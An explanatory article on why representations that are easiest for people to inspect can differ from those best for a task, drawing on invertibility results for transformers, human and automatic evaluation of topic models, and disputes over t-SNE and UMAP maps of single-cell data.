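# When the representation that is best for people to inspect differs from the one that is best for the task

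## What a representation is, and why reading it and using it can call for different ones

In machine learning, a representation is what a trained model computes from an input, usually as a list of numbers, and uses in its later computations. An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a few hundred numbers and computes a label from them. A language model turns each piece of a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, updates the list at each layer, and predicts the next piece from the final version. Training adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are good, and those weights determine the representations, which nobody writes by hand.

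A representation has to serve the task, and someone who oversees the model would also like to look at it and say what it contains. The representation that is best for one of these purposes is often poorly suited to the other.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input, and a representation is the activations at a chosen place in the network. A head is a component that takes a representation as input and produces one kind of output. The last layer of the image classifier, for example, is a head that turns a few hundred numbers into a score for each label. Several heads can use the same representation. An inspection head is one whose output goes to a human overseer and plays no part in the task.

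Researchers also use linear probes. To fit one, they collect a network's activations on many inputs, label each input with some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and train a simple classifier to predict the property from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe predicts the property on new inputs, a weighted sum is enough to recover that property from the activations. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description.

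### Readable to whom, and by what test

Inspectability is how well a person with limited time can say what a representation contains, or predict its behaviour, as measured by a stated test. It depends on who the person is. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a medical prediction whose explanation uses the word "intraepithelial", which may be just what a doctor needs but meaningless to the patient. Inspectability also depends on the time available, since an analyst with a week and a computer can extract things that nobody sees in a minute.

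How easy a representation is to inspect depends on the test. In an intruder test, a person sees several items that the model groups together plus one from elsewhere, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't belong. If people do no better than chance, the grouping means nothing to them. In a prediction test, a person sees inputs that strongly activate a feature, then predicts which new inputs will activate it. For written solutions, the test is whether a reader can tell correct ones from incorrect ones within a time limit. A good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another. For example, a proof can be easy to check even when the activations that produced it are opaque.

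Researchers often use linear probes in place of human readers because probes require few resources, but the same caution applies to them. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) point out in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* that a probe's score reflects both the representation and the observer fitted to it.

### The same behaviour from different codes

Write the model as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h computes the representation and c is the head. Now take any invertible map g, meaning any rewriting of the code that a second map, g⁻¹, undoes exactly. Build a new model whose representation is g(h(x)) and whose head first applies g⁻¹ and then c. Its output is

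c(g⁻¹(g(h(x)))) = c(h(x)) = f(x).

The two models give the same output on every input, so no test of task behaviour can tell them apart. But g could scramble a tidy code until it is unrecognisable, or unscramble a messy one so that it is easy to read. Task behaviour alone therefore does not determine how readable the representation is.

Real language models have a good deal of this freedom. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can rotate the list of numbers passing between the blocks of a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) without changing the output. The weights at the entrance of each block undo the rotation, and those at the exit reapply it. Between blocks the model only divides each list by its length, which a rotation does not change. Some transformers also subtract the list's average, which a rotation would disturb,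 but the subtraction can be built into the neighbouring weights. Ashkboos and colleagues chose the rotation to compress the model, not to make it easier to read, and it let them cut up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its task performance.

The theorem covers only rotations. Coordinates can be changed less freely inside the blocks because, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains, most of the nonlinear steps depend on a particular coordinate system.

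A rotation is enough, though, to make a tool for reading one representation fail on another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. A dictionary of features fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, the dictionary worked nearly as well as on the copy it was fitted to. Nobody has yet repeated the test on large models.

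*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull but represent it differently inside. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one network draws one image, and each hidden unit can also be drawn as an image. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network by repeatedly picking pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second to draw the same skull by the usual method, gradient descent. It had the same architecture but started from random weights. The outputs look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, distinct units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can open and close the mouth. In the trained network, the units' images look like patchwork, symmetry appears only at the output, and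 changing a weight smears the picture.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the second network is just the first one in rotated coordinates. They looked at the units in an alternative basis and moved the weights in random directions that favour no basis, and the disorder remained. The example is still a toy, and the evidence rests on visual judgement of the pictures. A follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that orderly representations like the bred network's are rare among all those that solve a given problem.

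Two representations that give the same predictions can also differ in what they contain. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this with a simpler construction than the invertible map. He appends any extra fact to the representation and lets the head ignore it, which changes the contents but not the predictions. He proves that behaviour determines a property of the representation exactly when every permitted pair of representation and head with that behaviour shares the property. In an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of photographs to be classified as water birds or land birds, he trained networks by five methods and matched them for performance, with test accuracy between 87.7% and 89.0%. The representation spread over about 36 independent directions under plain training, but only about two under two methods that compress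 it. A linear probe for the photograph's background, which the task does not ask for, scored 88.7% after plain training and 82.1% after one of the compression methods.

### Two digits and their sum

For example, a model might receive two independent digits, a and b, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, and have to output their sum. There are 100 equally likely pairs, so identifying the pair takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

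| Code | Value when a = 7, b = 2 | Bits held | What became of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (7, 2) | 6.64 | in plain view |
| a + b | 9 | 4.03 | discarded |
| (a + b, a − b) | (9, 5) | 6.64 | re-encoded |

The code a + b is all the task needs. It takes 4.03 bits because the 19 possible sums are not equally likely. Ten pairs give 9, for example, but only one gives 18. The missing 2.61 bits are the average uncertainty about the pair that remains once the sum is known. The uncertainty depends on the sum, since a sum of 17 narrows a to 8 or 9, while a sum of 9 leaves all ten digits equally likely. No reader can recover the lost information from the sum alone, because no computation on a code can increase the information it carries about something else (a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality).

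The code (a + b, a − b) stores neither digit directly, so a person who looks at 9 and 5 doesn't see that a is 7. But half the sum of the two coordinates is a, and half their difference is b, so a linear probe would recover both digits perfectly. A code that is harder to read numbers the 100 pairs in random order and stores only the number. A linear probe recovers almost nothing from it, although anyone with the list can look up both digits at once.

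So discarded information consists of facts about the input that the representation no longer holds. Re-encoded information consists of facts it still holds in a form that a person cannot read directly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the second idea into mathematics. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher: in the classical theory these carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, which is no comfort to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The usable information in X about Y is the drop in the reader's best achievable prediction error (measured as expected log loss) when X becomes available:

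I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two codes related by an invertible map are then equally useful. With a smaller V, the two codes are not equally useful, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

A language model's activations can preserve the whole prompt in a form that people can't readily read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts lead to different final activations, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same final activations. Given the activations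 at every position in one layer of the small model GPT-2, their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens (word pieces) each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. The prompt can in principle be recovered from the final position alone, but there is no efficient method for doing so. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute. When a person or a probe fails to find some fact about the prompt in the activations, the fact is therefore more likely to have been re-encoded than lost.

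A representation may contain a property that a probe fails to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones did. Conversely, a powerful enough probe may learn the property itself and rely little on the representation. Even when a property is present and a probe finds it, the model may not use it, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between availability and use. In the code (a + b, a − b), for example, a probe easily finds the difference of the digits, but the head copies the first coordinate, so the answer never depends on the second.

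### Where the conflict comes from

If rewriting a representation took no resources, making it readable would not conflict with making it useful for the task. Any code that had kept the relevant facts could be put into a readable form, and the head would adjust to the change. The conflict arises only when rewriting is limited, and the digits example shows how those limits work.

If the representation can hold only one number, and the head can only scale it and add a constant, then the number has to be the sum a + b, up to scaling, and a can't be recovered from it. If the head can do more, the representation can be the single number 10a + b. This displays 7 and 2 as 72, which anyone can read, but the head must separate the digits before adding them. If the representation can hold two numbers instead, (a, b) works with the original simple head. Real networks face both limits. Their heads are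 often a single linear layer, and when they have too few dimensions, they can store more features than dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Training and computing time add looser limits. Gradient descent doesn't favor an orderly code unless designers build in that preference, so it can settle on a patchwork even when an orderly code would work as well. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) observes that a transformer could run one simple algorithm while storing the intermediate results in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer. It enforces the task's symmetries at every layer to make the algorithm easier to extract. Computing time matters because a head that has to undo a complicated g must do so for every input.

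Under fixed limits, the trade-off frontier is the set of designs where improving either task performance or inspectability would worsen the other. In the earlier case of one number and a linear head, suppose the code is a + t·b for some constant t. We can measure task performance as the share of the variance in the sum that the head can predict, and inspectability as the share of the variance in a that a linear probe can predict.

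| Code | Task score | Inspectability of a |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100% | 50% |
| a + ½b | 90% | 80% |
| a | 50% | 100% |
| a + 2b | 90% | 20% |

The first three codes lie on the frontier, as do the codes for every other value of t between 0 and 1. The fourth lies below it, because it matches a + ½b on the task but is much worse for the reader. An accurate but unreadable model may lie on the frontier, where more readability would mean less accuracy, or below it, where a more readable model could have been just as accurate. Comparing two existing models rarely shows which is the case. The frontier also changes with the limits on the code. If a second coordinate is allowed, (a, b) scores 100% both on the task and for the reader.

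### The question for alignment

People who work on AI alignment want overseers to be able to see what a system represents. They can make one readable representation that both the task and the inspector use, or they can let the task keep its own representation and attach an inspection head to translate it. The head can translate information that has been re-encoded, but it can't recover a fact the overseer needs if the task representation has discarded it. Which design is better, and under what limits, is an open question.

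## Topic models: better prediction, less readable topics

A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents without anyone labelling the documents first. Political scientists, literary scholars and biologists use topic models on archives too large to read. The topics are the model's representation. Researchers use them to predict which words a document will contain, and read them to learn what the archive is about. Until 2009, researchers mostly measured how well the topics predicted words and assumed that people could make sense of them.

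A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. If β_k(w) is the probability of word w in topic k, and θ_d(k) is the share of topic k in document d, the model gives each word in the document the probability

p(w | d) = Σ_k θ_d(k) · β_k(w).

Suppose "film" has probability 0.02 in a topic about cinema and 0.001 in a topic about business. In an article that is 70% cinema and 30% business, its probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. The model ignores word order. Each topic has a probability for every one of thousands of words, so people look only at the five or ten most probable.

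The usual measure of task performance is held-out likelihood. Researchers set some documents aside and learn the topics from the rest. For each unseen document, they estimate the topic mixture and average the log probability of its words under the model. Perplexity is the same score on a scale where lower is better. Neither score measures whether people can tell what a topic is about.

### The intruder tests

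*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) reports a study in which people judged the topics. It compared three models that differ in how they treat each document's mixture of topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each mixture freely. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes the mixtures follow a common distribution in which topics occur nearly independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) lets some topics tend to occur together. Chang and colleagues fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and held back a fifth of each collection. The table gives the log likelihood per held-out word, where numbers closer to zero are better.

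| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Times*, 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *Times*, 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| *Times*, 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

All three models predict better with more topics. Chang and colleagues describe the CTM as generally the best predictor, which slightly overstates these results, since it leads in three of the six rows. It leads in five of six on their other measure, the average rank a model gives to the words that do appear. The differences are small. In the last row, the CTM assigns about 4% more probability per word than LDA.

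The word-intrusion task is an intruder test on the five most probable words of a topic. The intruder is a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Chang and colleagues illustrate the task with this item:

dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Almost everyone picks "apple". A judge guessing at random would be right one time in six. One LDA topic from the *Times* had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

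The topic-intrusion task tests the mixtures. A judge reads a document's title and opening sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics the model weights most heavily in the document, and the judge tries to pick out the fourth, which has little weight. The judges' choices matched the models' mixtures well for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop" but poorly for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

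Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, completed each item. LDA's topics scored best on word intrusion in most settings, and the CTM's scored worst despite its good predictions. As the number of pLSI topics grew, the model's likelihood improved but its topics became harder to read. In Chang and colleagues' plots, word-intrusion scores tended to fall as likelihood rose. On topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI again generally beat the CTM, and the CTM's scores fell as its likelihood rose.

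The study gives good evidence that likelihood is a poor guide to readable topics, but weaker evidence that raising likelihood makes topics less readable. Each trend line runs through only three points, one for each number of topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) later calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that a comparison of this kind needs at least fifteen judges per topic. Chang and colleagues also point out that the test may be harder on the CTM because its topics are correlated, so the intruder may come from a closely related topic and fit in rather well.

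### Why the scores part

Likelihood depends on every word in the test documents, but a reader sees only the top five words of each topic. A model can therefore increase its likelihood by predicting hundreds of less common words slightly better, without changing the words the reader sees. Adding topics helps because the model can then separate finer patterns of word use, which need not match anything that people have a name for.

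Co-occurrence also differs from shared meaning. In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) asked two experts from the US National Institutes of Health to rate 148 topics from a model of 300,000 grant and paper abstracts. The experts rated 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. The most common fault was called chaining. For example, a topic led by "acids", "fatty" and "nucleic" combines the products of fat breakdown with the building blocks of DNA because both are linked to the word "acids". The smallest topics were almost always poor, which is a problem because users generally want many specific topics.

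Readable and muddled topics can have exactly the same likelihood. Suppose a collection has two topics, sport and money, and every document is between one quarter and three quarters sport. Replace these topics with A, which is three quarters sport and one quarter money, and B, which is the reverse. A document that was three quarters sport is now all A, and one that was half sport is now half A and half B. Every word has the same probability in every document as before, so the likelihood is the same, but the top words of A and B may now mix "goal" with "shares". No information is lost, because 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B gives back the sport topic. This is the invertible rewriting described in the previous section. pLSI leaves the mixtures free, so fitting it does not favor the clean version.

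The topics may be fine, and the list of top words a bad way to show them. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (Airoldi and Bischof, 2012) tested something close to this by ranking words on both their frequency and their exclusivity, which is how far a word's use is concentrated in one topic. This ranking pushes down words like "said" that are common everywhere. For each number of topics, 400 online workers took intruder tests. With ordinary lists from LDA, they found the intruder about half the time when there were few topics and 40% of the time when there were 100. Re-ranking the words of the same LDA model helped when there were few topics, but made almost no difference at 50 or 100. With a new model, designed to estimate more reliably how a word's use differs between topics, workers found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time at every size.

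In the larger models, a better display of the old representation was not enough, so Airoldi and Bischof had to change the representation itself. It is less clear whether this change hurts performance. They used a related version of their model, trained on editors' labels, to sort news articles into categories. It did somewhat worse than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on Reuters articles and better on *New York Times* articles. These results don't show a consistent loss in performance from making topics more readable, though the workers had judged a version trained without the labels.

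### Scores in place of readers

Human judges are slow and cost money, so researchers looked for a formula that would match their ratings. *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) scored a topic by how often pairs of its top words occur within ten words of each other in Wikipedia, relative to chance. On topics from news articles, the rank correlation between this score and human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.79 among the raters.

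Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, recommended a normalised version, NPMI (normalised pointwise mutual information), which became the standard. For a pair of words it is

NPMI(v, w) = log[ P(v, w) / (P(v) P(w)) ] / −log P(v, w),

where P(v, w) is the share of text windows that contain both words. If each word appears in 1% of windows and both appear together in 0.1%, they meet ten times as often as chance would predict, and NPMI is log 10 / log 1000, or one third. A topic's coherence score adds up or averages this over all pairs of its top words.

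Lau and colleagues also automated the intruder test and checked the results against the 2009 judgements. When they averaged over all of a model's topics, the correlation with people's judgements was above 0.9 in most cases where the reference texts matched the collection, although each of these correlations was calculated from nine models. For single topics it was about 0.6, while two groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.75. The method was therefore better at ranking these models than at identifying their bad topics.

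A poor topic model can get a high coherence score if it is designed to. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) deliberately built a poor model by grouping words of similar meaning. One of its topics began "prohibited", "forbid", "prohibiting", "prohibits". On Associated Press articles, it had the highest coherence score (NPMI) of five models, 0.18 against LDA's 0.16. But when judges had to find the topic that didn't belong to a document, they succeeded 39% of the time with this model and 84% with LDA.

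The same model also ranked first on one of the scores that Chang and colleagues had derived from human answers. That score compares the weight the model gives to the true intruder with the weight it gives to the judge's choice. Because the bad model gave nearly equal weight to every topic, the two weights were always close, and even random answers received almost perfect scores.

Mimno and colleagues had run into a milder form of the problem when they built a coherence score into the training of a topic model. The average score rose significantly, but the number of topics counted as bad did not fall significantly.

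By 2021, automatic scores had largely replaced human judges in evaluating topic models. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers that proposed neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None included a systematic human evaluation, and all relied on scores that earlier researchers had checked only on older kinds of model. Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen judges per topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly scored highest on NPMI. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better when judges rated the topics directly. In simulated comparisons where the human scores showed no meaningful difference, even the best automatic score found a significant one about one time in five.

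Part of the gap comes from rare words. Abbreviations from stock-market tables, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", nearly always appear together, so a topic made of them had an NPMI of 0.56, but judges rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government, with "city", "mayor" and "state" at the top, had an NPMI of 0.09, and every judge found its intruder. Judges said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and about 70% for D-VAE. Choosing models by NPMI therefore tends to favor topics that fewer people can read. Leaving out the judges who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

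The intruder test is also a proxy. Only 23% of judges found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", although the topic makes sense to someone who knows that the *Times* prints property listings. Mimno and colleagues found the opposite error, where a bad topic passed the test. The topic joined cannabinoids to an unrelated protein through the word "receptor", but eight of ten judges spotted the intruder "virus" because it was the most out of place. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) argues that word intrusion measures how well words go together, whereas interpretability concerns what a particular user can infer from them.

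Who judges the topics matters more when the collection is specialised. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, had subject experts label topics from Australian political tweets, and found that coherence scores did not reliably identify the best model or number of topics. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, had ten philosophy students make nearly 4,000 judgements on six kinds of topic model applied to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence at every size, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the students found its intruders 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the students found its intruders 90% of the time.

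Top2Vec and BERTopic both group documents by numerical representations of their text, but they use different methods to choose which words to display. Top2Vec takes the words closest to the centre of a group, and BERTopic takes words that are frequent in the group but less so elsewhere. This may explain some of the gap between them. Intruders also varied in difficulty, since those closer in meaning to the topic were harder to find, but the two models were still at opposite ends of the ranking after a correction for this. The uncertainty for individual models is large.

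In a second test, Prouteau and colleagues showed the students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec's topics were the easiest to tell apart but the hardest to make sense of one at a time, so which model is more readable depends on what the reader wants to do. *ProxAnn* (2025) argues for judging topics by how people use them. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) automates the intruder test again, using the language model GPT-4.1 to look for the odd one out among features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

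## Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data

A reader of a topic model sees only a few words from each topic. A flat map shows every item in a collection at once, as a dot, and the reader takes nearby dots for similar items. People can look at two dimensions, or three with some effort, but the representations that tasks use often have hundreds. (Inspection can also call for more dimensions than the task does, as with the wide feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.)

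Biologists who study single cells measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and usually compress the result to about 50 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Keeping only two of these directions can leave out nearly all the variation. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots 3,450 human genomes for which the first two directions account for 5.8% of the variance. Most single-cell biologists therefore draw their maps with t-SNE or UMAP, which put much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on preserving longer distances.

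### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) gave each item a position on a map of two or three dimensions. The algorithm begins in the original space, where item i is a list of numbers x_i. It converts the distances from i to all other items into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

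The width σ_i sets how fast the probability falls with distance. If σ_i is 1 and there are three other items, at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1.5%. The algorithm picks each σ_i so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, often 30. It then averages the probabilities for the two directions between each pair and rescales the results to give one probability p_ij per pair.

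On the map, where item i sits at y_i, the algorithm computes a second set of probabilities from a curve with a longer tail:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.

Then the algorithm moves the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij). Neighbours that end up far apart add a lot to this sum, so the algorithm pulls them together. It pushes apart pairs whose p_ij is close to zero, equally hard whether they were 10 or 20 apart in the original space, so the map loses the long distances. The map also distorts density, because a σ_i that adapts to each item makes tight and loose clusters look alike.

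McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a network instead. Their algorithm links each item to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

w(i → j) = exp(−max(0, d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i),

where ρ_i is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so that the nearest link always has weight 1. It chooses σ_i so that an item's weights add up to log₂ k, which is 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If the link has weight u in one direction and v in the other, the combined weight is u + v − uv, so 0.5 and 0.4 make 0.7. On the map, the closeness s of two dots falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as they move apart, and the algorithm reduces

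−Σ [ w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s) ].

The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. According to de Bodt, McInnes and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger pull, which makes its clusters more compact.

Both methods give little weight to where whole clusters sit relative to each other. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that t-SNE represents this arrangement badly when used carelessly, and recommended starting the dots from their PCA positions. This helps, but no starting position removes the geometric limit.

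### Ten clusters at equal distances

Three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from all three has to leave the plane, which makes a tetrahedron. Each further point needs a further dimension, so ten equidistant points need nine. (To construct them, give each of the ten points a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other nine. Every pair is √2 apart, and because each point's coordinates add up to 1, all ten lie in a nine-dimensional slice.)

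A flat map of ten equidistant clusters must therefore misstate some distances, and one can work out by how much at least. Let d be the smallest distance between n points in a plane and D the largest. Draw a disc of diameter d around each point. The discs don't overlap, and together they span at most D + d. No shape with that span has more area than a disc of diameter D + d, so n·d² ≤ (D + d)², which gives

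D / d ≥ √n − 1.

If ten clusters are all equally far apart in the original data, a two-dimensional map must still show some pair more than twice as far apart as another. With 10,000 equidistant points, the largest distance on the map is at least 99 times the smallest.

Chari and Pachter (2023) write in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the theorem they rely on, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Their figure equals 8 ln(10,000) / 0.2², which is enough for any arrangement of 10,000 points. A particular dataset may need far fewer, and points that lie in a plane need only two, so the distortion in a map of real cells has to be measured.

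### Distortion in maps of cells

Chari and Pachter measured how well two-dimensional maps preserve each cell's neighbours, using several datasets, mostly of mouse cells. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data and its 30 nearest on the map, then computed the share of all the listed cells that appeared on only one list. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Some of this loss occurs before the map is drawn, since the compressed PCA codes also matched the gene data poorly, particularly in large datasets. But the maps also matched the PCA codes they were drawn from poorly, with an average above 0.8, or at most about ten shared neighbours.

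Rankings of cell types by how close they are to one another on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the corresponding rankings in the gene data.

One set of mouse embryo cells contained more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight equidistant cells, some with small distances between them and some with large ones. On the map, both kinds of group were scattered in the same way. In this dataset and one other, the ratio of largest to smallest distance within a group grew 4- to 200-fold. Geometry alone doesn't force a ratio near 200, since eight equidistant points can be placed in a plane with a ratio of 2.25 by putting one at the center of a regular ring of seven. A map that has to place thousands of other cells can't give every group its best arrangement, but much of the stretching probably occurs because the methods do little to preserve long distances.

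### The elephant

In the best-known part of their paper, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to place cells inside an arbitrary outline, such as an elephant, while preserving the distances between cells as well as it could. They scored the elephant-shaped map on two correlations with the gene data, one for the distances between cell types and one for the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on spread. They concluded that the shapes in such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are counter-productive even for exploration.

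Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion, because both correlations measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They checked how well a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its type. The accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. They also checked how many of a cell's nearest neighbours in the original data were still its neighbours on the map. t-SNE and UMAP always kept between 15% and 40% of them, and the other two kept less than 5%. So most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are cells of the same type, but not the cells nearest to it in the original data.

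The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, which could favour maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. Their reply is convincing about the elephant, which mainly shows that the two correlations are poor tests of a map. The deliberately bad topic model in the previous section revealed a similar problem with the coherence score. Lause and colleagues did not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, and they agree that t-SNE and UMAP maps distort distances and that nobody should run quantitative analyses on them.

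Studies still disagree about how well a cell's neighbours on the map predict its label. Chari and Pachter found that neighbours on the map predict it less well than neighbours in higher-dimensional codes, while Lause and colleagues found that the map does as well as the full gene data or better. The two teams used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours, and Chari and Pachter also compared the map with compressed codes.

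De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a way to notice things nobody was looking for. In their own work, maps revealed clusters of retracted papers among biomedical abstracts. Maps have also helped expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. Any such finding needs a separate test on the original data. They concede that the immediacy of a picture is also a danger, because a false impression is hard to dismiss.

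Both teams in the elephant dispute measured only computed scores, and neither tested what people conclude from a map. De Bodt and colleagues report that such user studies are rare. The few that exist suggest that people often ignore what a method was designed to preserve, that they like maps with well-separated groups, and that the best method depends on the task.

### Clustering on the map

*Using UMAP for Clustering*, from the developers of the standard UMAP software, umap-learn, suggests reducing data to about ten dimensions when the aim is to find clusters rather than draw them. It also recommends using more neighbours per item than for drawing, with no minimum spacing between points, and warns that UMAP can split a real cluster into several.

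Their worked example is more favourable to two-dimensional maps than this advice. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves other points unassigned, grouped only 17% of the images when run on 50 PCA dimensions, though almost without error. After UMAP reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped 99% of them, and the groups matched the digits with a score of 0.93 out of 1. The developers add that MNIST is unusually simple.

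Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, ran the comparison on harder data. They used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 200 photographs of each of 30 species in each run. The vision model DINOv3 converted each photograph into 1,280 numbers, and HDBSCAN then searched for clusters without being given the number of species. The agreement score reaches 1 when every cluster holds one species and every species has one cluster.

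| Code given to HDBSCAN | Dimensions | Agreement with species | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, unreduced | 1,280 | 0.813 | – |
| UMAP | 2 | 0.901 | 52.7 |
| UMAP | 8 | 0.937 | 37.0 |
| UMAP | 32 | 0.943 | 33.0 |
| UMAP | 256 | 0.942 | 33.8 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.937 | 37.3 |

UMAP does better with more dimensions, up to about 32, mainly because in two dimensions it breaks the 30 species into too many pieces. But every reduced code scores higher than the original, and the two-dimensional t-SNE map scores within 0.006 of the best. The reduction can't have added information about species, so the original code already contained that information in a form that HDBSCAN used badly. HDBSCAN needs dense regions, which are hard to find among 6,000 points in 1,280 dimensions, and the neighbour-based methods make them easier to find. When Markoff and colleagues gave a different clustering method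 the true number of species, it scored 0.920 on the original code and 0.958 on the t-SNE map.

Markoff and colleagues caution that HDBSCAN's clusters partly reflect the shapes t-SNE creates, not only the animals. In tests with very uneven numbers of photographs per species, the choice of map also affected species too rare to form a cluster. Under t-SNE, most of their images became outliers, which an expert would review, whereas UMAP mostly merged them into the clusters of similar-looking species.

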